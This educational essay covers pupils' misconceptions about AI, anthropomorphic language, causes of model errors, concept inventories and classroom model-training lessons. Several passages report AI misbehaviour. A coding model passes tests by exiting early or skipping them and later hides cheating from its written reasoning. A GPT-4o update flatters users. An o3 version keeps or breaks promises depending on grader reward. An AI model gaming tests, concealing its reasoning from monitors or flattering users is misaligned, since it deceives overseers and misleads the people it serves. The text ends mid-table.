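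The foundation's main argument is that students take the human words literally. If they hear that AI thinks, they may suppose that it also has emotions, intentions and a moral character. They may then defer to it, become attached to it and so be easier to manipulate, or regard it as magic and lose interest in how it works. Bahr (2026) argues similarly in *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence* that people who hear that AI "learns" assume it learns as they do, and people who hear that it "decides" assume it has intentions.

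Words can mislead students who know nothing else about a subject. Ten of the Finnish pupils thought that AI was something *people* do, such as planning ahead or pretending to know things. The Finnish word for AI is *tekoäly*. *Äly* means intelligence, and *teko* can mean "artificial" or "an act." One pupil who had never heard the word guessed, "Quick decisions?" But these answers show the effect of an unfamiliar name on its own, which may be much larger than the effect of a teacher saying "learns" during an explanation.

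The foundation's leaflet cites research on the harms of anthropomorphism but describes no comparison of classes taught with different words. It would be simple to give two groups the same lesson, telling one that "the model learned" and the other that "training adjusted the model," and then ask both about each of the four claims. Children also seem to move less automatically from believing that AI thinks to believing that it feels than the leaflet suggests. A third of the children in the puzzle study thought AI was simply smart, but the researchers still found that children saw emotions as beyond it.

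The first argument for keeping the words is convenience. "The model learned to run to the right" is much shorter than an accurate sentence about parameters and scores, and people say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without being misled. The foundation itself accepts that anthropomorphism can help younger pupils with some science topics, such as the tides. But it argues that the risk grows as the subject gets closer to real intelligence, which would make AI about the worst case.

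Some of the words are also technical terms. In computing, *learning* has long meant getting better at a task through experience or data. *Reasoning* is now the usual name for the working that a model writes before its final answer. Dangol and colleagues explain that developers post-train "reasoning models" to produce this working, and that the models learn to recheck false assumptions and break hard problems into steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes "verbatim excerpts from its reasoning," where "its" refers to Claude. A student whose teacher has banned the word will not understand this use of it.

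The word "surprised" is harder to defend. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote of a new mathematical result that "Even Claude was surprised by its own finding." People could observe that Claude expressed doubt in writing and reached the result after some encouraging prompts. The word adds a claim about feelings, and the foundation's advice is good here. The foundation also points out that developers may benefit when users see their products as human.

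A sentence in neutral words can still be false. In the foundation's own sample description, a language model compares the user's prompt with the vast dataset it was trained on. This description uses no human verbs but repeats the storage belief. Mentioning developers in every sentence can mislead too. "Developers trained the system to be polite" is fine, but "developers trained the system to skip the difficult tests" is false if they never wanted that. Emphasizing developers may also have confused some students in Marx and colleagues' workshop.

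The sensible policy is probably to use "learns" and "reasons" after explaining them, and to save the strictness for "feels" and "wants."

### "It's just a stochastic parrot"

The phrase *stochastic parrot* ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as stitching together sequences of words by probability, without reference to their meaning. They wrote this before developers routinely trained models on tasks with checkable results. Many people now use the phrase, or the comparison with a phone's autocomplete, to correct anyone who attributes human qualities to AI. Bahr, who researches misconceptions about AI at Heidelberg University, wrote in September 2026 that today's leading models are "just stochastic parrots with good marketing." If a chatbot says it is hungry, he writes, it is just repeating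 what occurs most often in its data.

Bahr is right that the sentence "I'm hungry" is no evidence of hunger, but his explanation of it is wrong. If asked "Are you hungry?", a current chatbot will say something like "I'm an AI, so I don't eat." That answer is rare in conversations between people, but post-training has made it likely from a chatbot.

Spelled out, the correction is an argument:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
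2. Therefore, it can only repeat the text it was trained on.
3. Something that only repeats text can't reason or produce anything new.
4. Therefore, a chatbot can't reason or produce anything new.

Step 1 is true of pretraining but leaves out post-training. A finished model still produces one token at a time, but after reinforcement learning its probabilities also reflect which answers scored well, not just what a person would have written next.

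The argument fails at step 2, even without post-training. Even the little word table produced a new sentence, "Paris is in Italy", though it was false. Predicting text *well* can take more than recombining words. Suppose a text contains two eight-digit numbers with a plus sign between them, followed by an equals sign. There are about 8 quadrillion such pairs, far more than the K2 Team's pretraining text could contain, so a model can reliably predict what follows only by working out the sum in some way. The grid puzzles that the children solved are a harder example. The puzzles' designers built them so that stored facts would help little, and Dangol and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on them in December 2024.

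Research mathematics directly contradicts the conclusion. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a regular way. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, an operator always maps at least one line into itself. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind that physicists use in quantum theory, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. This is the invariant subspace problem.

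The answer is no. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. An internal Claude model had found the proof on November 14, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The proof is also written in Lean, and independent auditors ran it through three proof checkers and confirmed that it answers the question mathematicians had asked (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²*, 2026).

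The literature contained no established answer for Claude to repeat, and the proofs claimed there reached the opposite conclusion from Claude's. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that every such operator has an invariant subspace, but withdrew the proof when someone found a gap in it. Per Enflo claimed the same result in 2023. A system that only repeated its training text would have said that the problem was open, or that the answer was yes.

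A defender of the parrot view could reply that Claude recombined existing ideas, and this is partly true. While working on the proof, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a more modest version of the problem. OpenAI's operator keeps its building blocks separate, while Claude's operator links copies of the same block through small disturbances. But mathematicians also build on each other's work. If "recombining" is broad enough to include solving a famous problem by changing someone else's method, then something that only recombines can produce new things, and step 3 fails instead of step 2.

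Mertala and Fagerlund recommend an exercise by Bender in which students replace "AI" with "mathy maths" in sentences that say it thinks or decides. The exercise helps students notice loaded verbs, but they can't use it to judge whether a sentence is true, since "mathy maths solved the invariant subspace problem" sounds as silly as "mathy maths is in love."

The belief that AI only predicts words can also be a misconception, because a student who holds it will expect chatbots to fail at any problem nobody has solved before. Dangol and colleagues warn that existing ways of teaching about AI encourage false ideas about what the latest models can't do.

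### What a teacher can say about each claim

A teacher can say that a model does learn, in the sense that training makes it better at a task, but that it learns differently from a student. A model pretrains on trillions of words, whereas by common estimates a thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. It also doesn't learn from its own successes unless developers train it on them. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that when Cook asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days later, Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. A person who had just solved a famous problem would remember doing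 so. Scientists still disagree about how much the two kinds of learning have in common, and some think that the brain also learns language partly by predicting upcoming words.

Experts disagree most about what it means for an AI system to understand. Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because nothing connects the words to the world. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that large models do understand what they write. The best models now understand a great deal if understanding an idea means being able to explain it and apply it correctly to new problems, but this is much less clear if understanding requires physical experience, such as having seen a sunset or held a cup. Without settling the question, teachers can tell students that a model often uses ideas correctly in new cases but sometimes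 fails where a person who understood would not, so they should test it on the task at hand.

Nobody has a reliable test for feelings in a machine. A chatbot that says it is sad gives little evidence either way, because text by sad people is common in its training data. Its denials are also weak evidence, since developers can train a model to deny having feelings. Hunger is easier to rule out because a chatbot has no body. Many researchers doubt that current systems feel anything, but others, including the philosopher David Chalmers, take seriously the possibility that some future ones will. An accurate answer that most students can follow is "We have no good evidence that chatbots have feelings, and what they say about themselves doesn't count as evidence."

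Flatly denying that AI has intentions could do more harm than denying that it has other human traits. A model can pursue a goal in the sense that it chooses steps toward a result and tries others when those fail. In Højmark and colleagues' study, for example, the late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending largely on which choice the grader would reward, according to its documents. Some philosophers would call that a real intention, and others would say that talk of goals is only a convenient way to predict what the system does, but the prediction is useful either way. A teacher can say that a model may act toward goals that nobody meant to give it, and that this doesn't require human motives such as ambition or spite. To check understanding, the teacher can describe a model with a difficult task, a forbidden shortcut and a grader that checks only the result, and ask students what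 might go wrong.

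## What students believe about AI errors

A student can know that a chatbot's behavior comes from training and still misjudge its mistakes. She may believe that AI output is exact and objective, that more data always improves it, that errors come from a bad prompt or bad data, or that an error is a bug a programmer can find in the code. Researchers have less evidence about how common these beliefs are than about whether students think AI is programmed or humanlike. Each belief contains some truth, which makes it harder to correct, and each leads to wrong predictions about failures whose causes are known.

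### "AI is exact and objective"

Marx and colleagues suggest that the belief in exactness comes from programming, where students expect the same input to give the same result every time. They don't report how many students held this belief. Of the 25 studies that Bewersdorff and colleagues reviewed, only one, a survey of science teachers, reported the belief that AI is infallible and can be 100% objective. The same survey found the opposite beliefs, that AI makes mistakes and that it is always biased. Bahr calls "AI decisions are objective" one of the most persistent misunderstandings but gives no figures.

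Some students don't assume AI is accurate. Education Week (2025) quotes a middle-school student who avoided it for a final presentation because the information had to "be 100% true." But a student can say that AI makes mistakes and still not question a particular answer. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites earlier research in which children were more likely to trust AI too much on unfamiliar subjects, largely because of how it presents information. A survey question about whether AI can be wrong would not measure this tendency.

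Being objective is also different from being exact. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high for everyone is impartial, but its readings are still wrong.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with no web search. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong, and so were the years, since the correct year was 2001.

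If AI were exact, the three systems would have agreed, and a system without the information would have returned nothing. Training explains why neither happened. The title of a particular dissertation, like a person's birthday, follows no pattern that a model could learn. But thousands of titles have a similar form, so the model can produce one that sounds right.

The invented titles were therefore well written, and a student who judges an answer by how it sounds would not notice anything wrong. Many students judge answers this way. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked computer engineering students how they spot hallucinations, just over half of the useful comments described an impression, such as an answer seeming illogical, and the rest described a check. One student said that if the answer changes each time he asks, the model is probably guessing. This test is sensible and would have exposed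 the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it won't expose an error that the model repeats every time.

### "More data always makes it better"

The evidence that students hold this belief is also thin. Marx and colleagues base it on three earlier studies, at least one of which looked at non-expert adults rather than school students. Bahr lists it too, again without figures. A student who holds this belief might click squares at random to give a tic-tac-toe program more games to learn from.

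A student would have good reason to think that the amount of training data matters, since training on more text is one of the main reasons language models have improved. But adding data won't correct a flaw that the new data share with the old.

The clearest example is a 2016 experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained an image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. They deliberately chose photographs that had snow in the background for the wolves but not for the huskies. The classifier then mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky.

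The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, including both mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them which parts of each image had influenced the prediction. After that, three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

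More photographs of the same kind would not expose the flaw in the rule "snow means wolf", although a student who believes that more data fixes such errors would say that 20 photographs were too few. With 1,000 wolves in snow and 1,000 huskies on grass, the rule would still get all 2,000 right, so training would not favor a rule about the animals.

If we add 50 photographs of huskies in snow to the original 2,000, the snow rule gets those 50 wrong and its score drops to 97.6%, so a better rule could now raise the score during training. If we add the same 50 to the 200,000 photographs, the snow rule still scores 99.98%, so the 50 have much less effect on training.

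Students may not easily learn about data quality. In the workshop by Marx and colleagues, ninth-graders tested their own image classifiers against unfamiliar backgrounds and discussed what makes good training data, but their scores on the data quality questions didn't change significantly.

### "The prompt was bad, or the data were"

The best evidence on this belief comes from the survey by Shoufan and Esmaeil. In twenty comments about the causes of hallucination, students blamed the training data. Half of these comments were about gaps in the data, and most of the others were about false information in it. Several students blamed the prompt, and one said it might not be "well-structured and clear." Even more comments were about how the model generates text, so most of these students didn't blame the data alone. They were about to become computer engineers, though, and comparable figures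 for school pupils are missing.

Students who blame an AI error on an unclear prompt or inaccurate training data are often right. A vague question can get an irrelevant answer, and a model trained on false statements will repeat some of them. But students are mistaken if they think a clear prompt and accurate data would prevent all errors.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK." The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, and other chatbots went as high as 7. The question is clear and complete, and the mistake can be explained without any false statement about the word in the training data. A more likely cause is that language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so they don't get the word spelled out.

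Flattery is a more serious example. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several *reward signals*, separate measures of qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training favors answers with the best combined score. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

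This can happen even if no rating is false. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on user approval.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 5.4 | Honesty |
| 50% | 5.5 | 7.0 | Flattery |

The result changes once user approval counts for more than a third of the score, even though every rating stays the same.

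A student who blames the prompt would expect people who typed the same things before and after the update to get the same kind of answer. A student who blames the data would look for false statements in the training text, but correcting all of them would leave the preference for flattery in place. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. This test missed the problem because it rewarded agreeable answers, just as the new signal did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

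The thumbs-up ratings accurately recorded what users liked, so there was nothing in them to correct. The mistake was giving them too much influence over a model that was supposed to be honest as well as likable. A student could still call ratings that favor flattery "bad data", and in a sense they are. But if the term covers this mistake too, it covers nearly anything that goes wrong in training and no longer helps anyone work out what to fix.

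The same is true to different degrees of the other cases. The table includes a model that passed its tests without solving the task.

| Error | Was the training data false? | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented dissertation title | It need not have been | Giving credit for "I don't know," or letting the model search |
| Husky mistaken for a wolf | No, but it was unrepresentative | Photographs of huskies in snow |
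| Flattery after an update | No | Less weight on user approval |
| Passing tests without solving the task | No | Tests that the model couldn't get around |

"The data were bad" is a good explanation of the husky error, provided that "bad" includes "unrepresentative." It only partly explains the dissertation title error, because a model trained only on true sentences could still have too little information to produce the right title. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by proving that a pretrained model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether given statements are true, if half the statements to be judged are true.

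If someone never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than a coin toss at judging whether a proposed date is their birthday, so it gets about half of those judgments wrong. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so if the model names a date, it will almost always be wrong, as expected when 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

### "There must be a bug in the code"

A student in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey explained hallucination by saying that "these codes may have some errors." Bahr reports a related belief, that programmers understand exactly how an AI system reaches its conclusions. If they did, such a bug would be easy to find. Students who think programmers wrote a chatbot's behavior as rules may well expect its errors to be easy to find, but direct evidence of this is scarce.

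In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model they were training by reinforcement learning to write programs. Training rewarded code that passed automated tests. The model learned two tricks that worked on many tasks. One ended the program early with the signal that normally means success, so the remaining tests never ran. The other made the testing software skip the tests.

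Nobody wrote either trick into the model. A few of its attempts during training happened to use one, and training reinforced those attempts because they scored well. The programming tasks were sound, and the training code worked as designed.

A student who thinks AI errors come from bugs in the code would expect to find a faulty line, and in this case she would be partly right. The testing script wrongly accepted an early exit as success, and a programmer could fix that. But the fix would only stop early exits from being rewarded in future. The model would keep using them until further training changed its parameters, and it might then learn to exploit another weakness in the tests.

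### How developers repair a model

Developers can return to an earlier version of a model, train it further, change the measure or data used in training, or add instructions and filters around it. OpenAI used two of these methods within a couple of days of the flattering update. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

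Restoring an old version is the closest of these to undoing a mistake in a program, and it works because the company has kept the old parameters. But it also undoes the update's other changes. The April update was also meant to improve ChatGPT's memory and give it fresher data, and OpenAI couldn't remove only the flattery from the new parameters.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier problem that took much longer to fix. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The investigators eventually noticed that the word was especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, so they were nearly 80 times as likely as other responses to mention one.

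The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. OpenAI applied this signal only when training the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers given without that personality. Some of the model's answers also became training examples, which reinforced the habit.

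Finding this cause was a lot like debugging, but fixing it was different. OpenAI dropped the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. The next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training, and it also had a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the goblins back. The command is useful only because the instruction did not remove the habit from the model.

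Filters have a similar limit because they block a model's outputs without changing how it produces them. They can also block useful answers. For example, a filter that removes every answer containing "goblin" would get in the way of a student asking about folklore. OpenAI faced this problem when it searched its training data for other overused animals and found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

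Changing the measure is a more fundamental fix, but it can create a new problem. Baker and colleagues penalized their model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating on the tests. The model learned to leave out those mentions but often kept cheating.

Researchers can also edit a model's parameters directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This comes closest to correcting one line, but the edit altered a large block of numbers. Later studies found that edited models often give answers about related facts that don't fit the edit. A model might say that the tower is in Rome but give directions to it from the Louvre as if it were still in Paris.

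Developers also have to check whether a repair worked. A programmer can read the corrected line in a handwritten program, but developers of a trained model have to collect many answers and count how often the error still appears. A low count is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of questions they tested.

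## How understanding of AI is tested

A teacher could check whether a lesson changed students' beliefs about AI by asking them how well they now understand it, and much of the research on AI literacy does roughly this. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that a 2024 review by Lintner found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which use self-ratings. Jeffrey Jones of Oregon Health & Science University reviewed 39 studies of students in higher education and also found mostly self-ratings.

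### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a self-rating measures what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself. This matters even more with misconceptions, because students are often sure of them. A student who thinks programmers wrote ChatGPT's answers as rules can honestly rate her understanding as good. If a lesson shows her she was wrong, her rating may fall even though her understanding has improved.

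Students' ratings of their own understanding can also rise without a change in a related belief. After the chatbot-building course that Ozturk and colleagues studied, the older students rated their understanding of AI much higher, but they were no less likely to say they sometimes treat chatbots as if they had feelings.

Verí combined three studies in which German-speaking adults rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The average correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. If ratings and scores roughly follow bell curves and we pick two of these people at random, the one with the higher self-rating would have the higher test score about 52% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

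Flaws in the tests don't seem to explain the weak correlation between scores and self-ratings. In one of the three studies, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), that correlation was 0.04, but scores correlated 0.58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge. At 0.58, if two people took both tests, the one who scored higher on the first would also score higher on the second about 70% of the time.

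All three studies come from one research program and use versions of the same self-rating scale, so another scale might do better. In a separate study of 288 teachers, parts of a self-rating correlated with parts of a test at 0.07 to 0.24, which is higher but still weak.

There is less evidence about school students. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) had 116 French students in grades 8 and 9 fill in a questionnaire and then solve six science problems with a chatbot. The questionnaire covered, among other things, whether students knew ChatGPT's limits. Scores did not reliably predict how students handled the chatbot or how good their final answers were. But much of the questionnaire was about attitudes, such as trust, and nobody had validated it for this age group.

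### How to build a concept inventory

An ordinary knowledge test avoids the problem with self-ratings. *Developing and validating measures for AI literacy tests* describes one with 25 multiple-choice questions, which 2,390 students in grades 7 to 9 took. But a score of 15 out of 25 doesn't tell a teacher what a student believes about the other ten questions. A concept inventory can, because each wrong option points to a particular misconception. Developers usually build one in five steps:

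1. They interview students to find out what they believe and how they put it. Wrong options that a developer simply makes up may be ones that no student would believe, and students can then find the right answer by elimination.
2. They write questions that each have a correct answer and several *distractors*, which are wrong options based on the interviews.
3. They try the questions on students, drop distractors that hardly anyone chooses and reword whatever students misread. Some also have students explain their choices, since a student can pick the right option for a wrong reason.
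4. They have experts take the test. If the experts disagree about a question, it is either unclear or has no settled answer.
5. They give the test to a large group and analyze each question. A question that strong students miss as often as weak ones is probably measuring something else.

Concept inventory results are a poor basis for grades. According to *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026), the developers of the Force Concept Inventory recommended it for diagnosing misconceptions and evaluating teaching, but thought it had limited value for placing students in courses. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) advises attaching few or no consequences to the results, because high stakes encourage memorization. For example, a student who has memorized "the model doesn't store its training data" can answer a question about it correctly without believing it.

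### Three inventories for AI

The inventory with the largest published trial is for middle school students. Zhang, Perry and Lee (2024), in *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory*, tested it with 981 students and concluded that it is valid and reliable. It covers AI in general, logic systems (such as decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions), machine learning in general, and supervised learning (training on examples that people have labeled).

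Cheng (2022), in *Promoting Self-Efficacious Computer Science Education*, analyzed an earlier draft with 31 questions. By Cheng's count, 24 were about how systems learn from data, and students could answer only two by remembering definitions. One question describes an AI system trained on four pictures of broccoli and bananas, and students choose its most likely prediction.

The German Concept Inventory on Machine Learning tests students in grade 8 and above on seven concepts: how a model comes from data, who selects the data, why the output is a matter of probability, what developers program, how they check the model, what makes data good, and how training differs from use. Marx and Bergner explain in *Vorstellung eines Concept Inventory zum maschinellen Lernen (CIML)* that the questions need no technical vocabulary, so students can take the test before any lessons on the subject.

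Each concept comes up twice, once about unlocking a phone by face recognition and once about ChatGPT. This design is needed to find out whether a belief about AI works like a theory or is assembled from pieces. Marx and colleagues published their students' anonymized answers, so researchers could investigate this question without running a new study.

The third inventory is for people of any background who use AI without formal training in it. Mannila, Henry and colleagues (2026) present it in *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)* and call it a first draft. They took its wrong answer choices from earlier studies, experts and their own data.

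| Inventory | For | Format | How the developers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Middle school | 20 multiple-choice questions | Expert panels, interviews, 981 students, and 108 students tested before and after a course |
| Marx and colleagues | Grade 8 and above | 14 questions with 51 scored answers, mostly true-or-false | Trials with over 100 students, then 38 AI experts and 231 tenth-graders |
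| Mannila and colleagues | Non-experts | Multiple-choice questions with one correct answer | Repeated feedback from experts and non-experts |

### What a wrong answer reveals

In most of the German questions, students mark each of several statements true or false. One statement is correct, and the rest are based on misconceptions. The first statement in the table is the correct one from the question about how ChatGPT's model works. The other three illustrate what a false statement could look like for three of the misconceptions behind the test.

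| Statement about ChatGPT | What a student who marks it true probably believes |
|---|---|
| "The model generates text using rules it has learned itself" | The expert account |
| Developers wrote the rules it uses to form sentences | Programmed behavior |
| It saved its training texts and picks out passages that fit | Storage |
| It decides for itself which data it needs and collects them | Autonomous data acquisition |

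A student who marks both of the first two statements true may hold the weak form of the belief in programmed behavior. If she could choose only one option, she might pick the correct one, and the teacher would not find out about the other belief. A drawback of true-or-false statements is that a student who guesses will get about half of them right.

### Working out a gain

Marx and colleagues gave the German inventory to 83 ninth-graders before and after a three-hour workshop. The average score rose from 26.41 to 31.04 out of 51, so the normalized gain is:

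(31.04 − 26.41) / (51 − 26.41) = 4.63 / 24.59 = 0.188

The students gained a little under a fifth of the points they had been missing. That is slightly less than the average of 0.23 for the traditional physics courses in Hake's survey, though those were whole courses and used a different test.

The same rise looks much better when measured in standard deviations. Scores before the workshop had a standard deviation of 5.66, so the average rose by 0.82 standard deviations. This figure compares the improvement with how much students' scores varied before the workshop, rather than with how much they still had to learn. There was no comparison group, so neither figure measures how much of the rise the workshop caused. Students also took the second test right after the workshop and may have remembered some of the statements from the first.

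Before the workshop, the students averaged 26.41 points, close to the 25 or so expected from guessing every answer. They probably weren't all guessing, because independent guesses would give a standard deviation of only about 3.6. But a student who knows half of the answers and holds firm misconceptions about the rest will also score about 25, much like the student who reads decimals as whole numbers. A teacher has to look at the answers to individual statements to tell these students apart. Looking only at the total can also miss losses, since it rose after the workshop even though fewer students recognized the correct statement about ChatGPT's rules.

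### Answers that AI has overtaken

A concept inventory needs answers that stay correct. Newton's laws have not changed since the Force Concept Inventory came out in 1992, but AI has changed a great deal in the past two years. The first question in the draft that Cheng analyzed has students choose what AI can do "at the moment," and any answer key for it from 2022 is now badly out of date.

In September 2026 Bahr, a co-author of the inventory for non-experts, listed persistent misconceptions that he and his colleagues had documented. One is that a general AI, able to do any intellectual task a human can, already exists. Bahr responds that such a system remains science fiction and that every AI today is "narrow," or specialized for one task such as generating text.

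Experts can reasonably disagree about whether any current system is fully general, because that depends on how strictly they read "any intellectual task." But the claim that every AI is narrow is wrong. Generating text is hardly one narrow task if the text can be a proof, a program or the design of an electronic device, and Claude Fable 5.2 has produced all three. If a student rejects "every AI is narrow," we can't tell from her answer whether she learned about AI from films or has more accurate information than the answer key.

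Another item on Bahr's list is the claim that AI can generalize as humans do. Bahr replies that a model trained to recognize cats in photographs can't identify dogs, or even cats in unusual lighting, without more training. This is right about dogs if the model's only possible outputs are "cat" and "not a cat". It is too strong about lighting, since such a model often works in lighting that wasn't in its training photographs, though it sometimes fails. The reply also doesn't hold for all image models. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, can sort photographs into categories that a user names, with no further training.

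An answer key stating that a model can't go beyond its examples would also contradict the German inventory, which gives the expert view that a model captures patterns it can apply to new data. The inventory's answer that developers don't directly interpret a model's parameters is still mostly true, but it will become harder to defend as researchers learn to read models' internal patterns.

Even a few outdated answers in a test's key can distort a result. Suppose a test has 18 sound questions and two with outdated answers. Before a good course, a class averages 10 on the sound questions and is marked right on both of the others, for a total of 12. Afterwards it averages 14 on the sound questions but is marked wrong on both of the others, because the students now know better, so the total is 14. The normalized gain is 4/8, or 0.5, on the sound questions, but only 2/8, or 0.25, on the whole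 test.

### Choosing questions that will last

Test writers would avoid most of these problems if they kept only questions whose answers no new AI product could change. In practice, this means describing a particular system and asking students to predict what it will do. The broccoli and banana question passes because its answer depends only on the four pictures and the training method. The table applies this rule to two other questions.

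| Question that will age | Replacement that should last |
|---|---|
| Is every AI narrow? | A model's only possible outputs are "cat" and "dog." What could it answer when shown a horse? |
| Can a model generalize beyond its examples? | In a model's training photos, every wolf stands in snow and no husky does. What might go wrong with a new photo of a husky in snow? |

A question's description must not give away the answer. If a question about continuous learning says that a model's parameters stay fixed during use, students only have to repeat this. A better description states things a user could see or a company could do, such as switching off web search, and leaves students to supply the principle.

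A student may reason well about a two-output cat and dog model in questions like these and still believe that a chatbot looks everything up. An inventory therefore also needs some questions about products that students use, as the German one has, and those questions need to state the relevant settings.

The rule also excludes questions about what AI can do now, even though students need to know this. Teachers can still ask these questions if they date the answer key, check it every year and leave the questions out when they calculate score gains.

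## Teaching by having students train a model

The most common way to teach students where a model's behavior comes from is to have them train one. In the *data-driven approach*, students collect data, then train and test a model without seeing its inner workings. *Unpacking Approaches to Learning and Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Education* (Morales-Navarro and Kafai, 2024) found this approach in 55% of the studies of school lessons it reviewed. Other lessons focus on how the learning algorithm works, and some data-driven lessons also cover this briefly.

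Much of the approach's appeal is that it needs no programming and little mathematics. It also shows students directly that a computer's behavior can depend on examples instead of instructions, which many of them doubt. But they never see how the examples change the model, so they may assume it stores all of them.

### A lesson with Teachable Machine

Teachable Machine is a free website from Google that many of these lessons use. It trains *image classifiers*, models that sort pictures into categories. Suppose two students want a classifier that tells toy knights from toy horses:

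1. They create a category called "knight," hold a knight in front of the webcam and record a few dozen pictures. They do the same for "horse."
2. They click a button, and the website adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs mostly match the categories. This usually takes less than a minute.
3. They hold up toys that they haven't photographed. For each one, the model gives every category a percentage, such as 85% knight and 15% horse.
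4. They look for a pattern in the mistakes, change the pictures and train again.

Most of the learning should happen in the last step. If the students photographed every knight on a desk and every horse by a window, the model may call a horse on the desk a knight. They can fix this by photographing both toys in both places. Because the percentages always add up to 100, the model will also label an empty desk as one of the toys until the students add a third category for pictures with neither.

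Students can also measure how well the model works. Suppose they test it on 20 new pictures, ten of each toy, and it labels 12 of them "knight." Nine of those are knights and three are horses, so the model got nine knights and seven horses right.

- *Accuracy* is the share of all the pictures that it labeled correctly, 16/20 or 80%.
- *Precision* for knights is the share of the pictures labeled "knight" that do show a knight, 9/12 or 75%.
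- *Recall* for knights is the share of the knights that it found, 9/10 or 90%.

Recall is higher than precision because the model uses the label "knight" too often, so the students should check what the three mislabeled horses have in common. The test pictures have to be new, since a model can do well on its training pictures and badly on others. Students can get new pictures by testing one another's models, as 14 children aged 7 to 13 did in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, because a classmate will probably hold the toy differently.

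A few dozen pictures are enough only because Google had already trained most of the model on a large collection of images. The students train only the last part. A teacher should mention this, or students may conclude that anyone can train an entire image model in under a minute.

### What 83 ninth-graders learned

Marx and colleagues built their three-hour workshop around Teachable Machine for 83 German ninth-graders who had not studied machine learning at school. Their task was to make a museum app that recognizes works of art, with 3D-printed figurines standing in for the art. The students worked in pairs, photographed the figurines from several angles and swapped them with other pairs to get more varied pictures.

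The students then tested their classifiers on pictures the researchers had prepared with unfamiliar backgrounds and camera angles, and calculated accuracy, precision and recall. They discussed problems such as blurred pictures, retrained their models and put them into a simulated museum app. They looked inside a model only at the end, when the teacher explained decision trees and the students played a game about them.

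The overall normalized gain on the German concept inventory was small, at 0.19, and scores changed significantly on only five of its 14 questions. Seven of the 14 questions are about unlocking a phone by face recognition, and the other seven are about ChatGPT.

| Concept | Normalized gain, face recognition | Normalized gain, ChatGPT |
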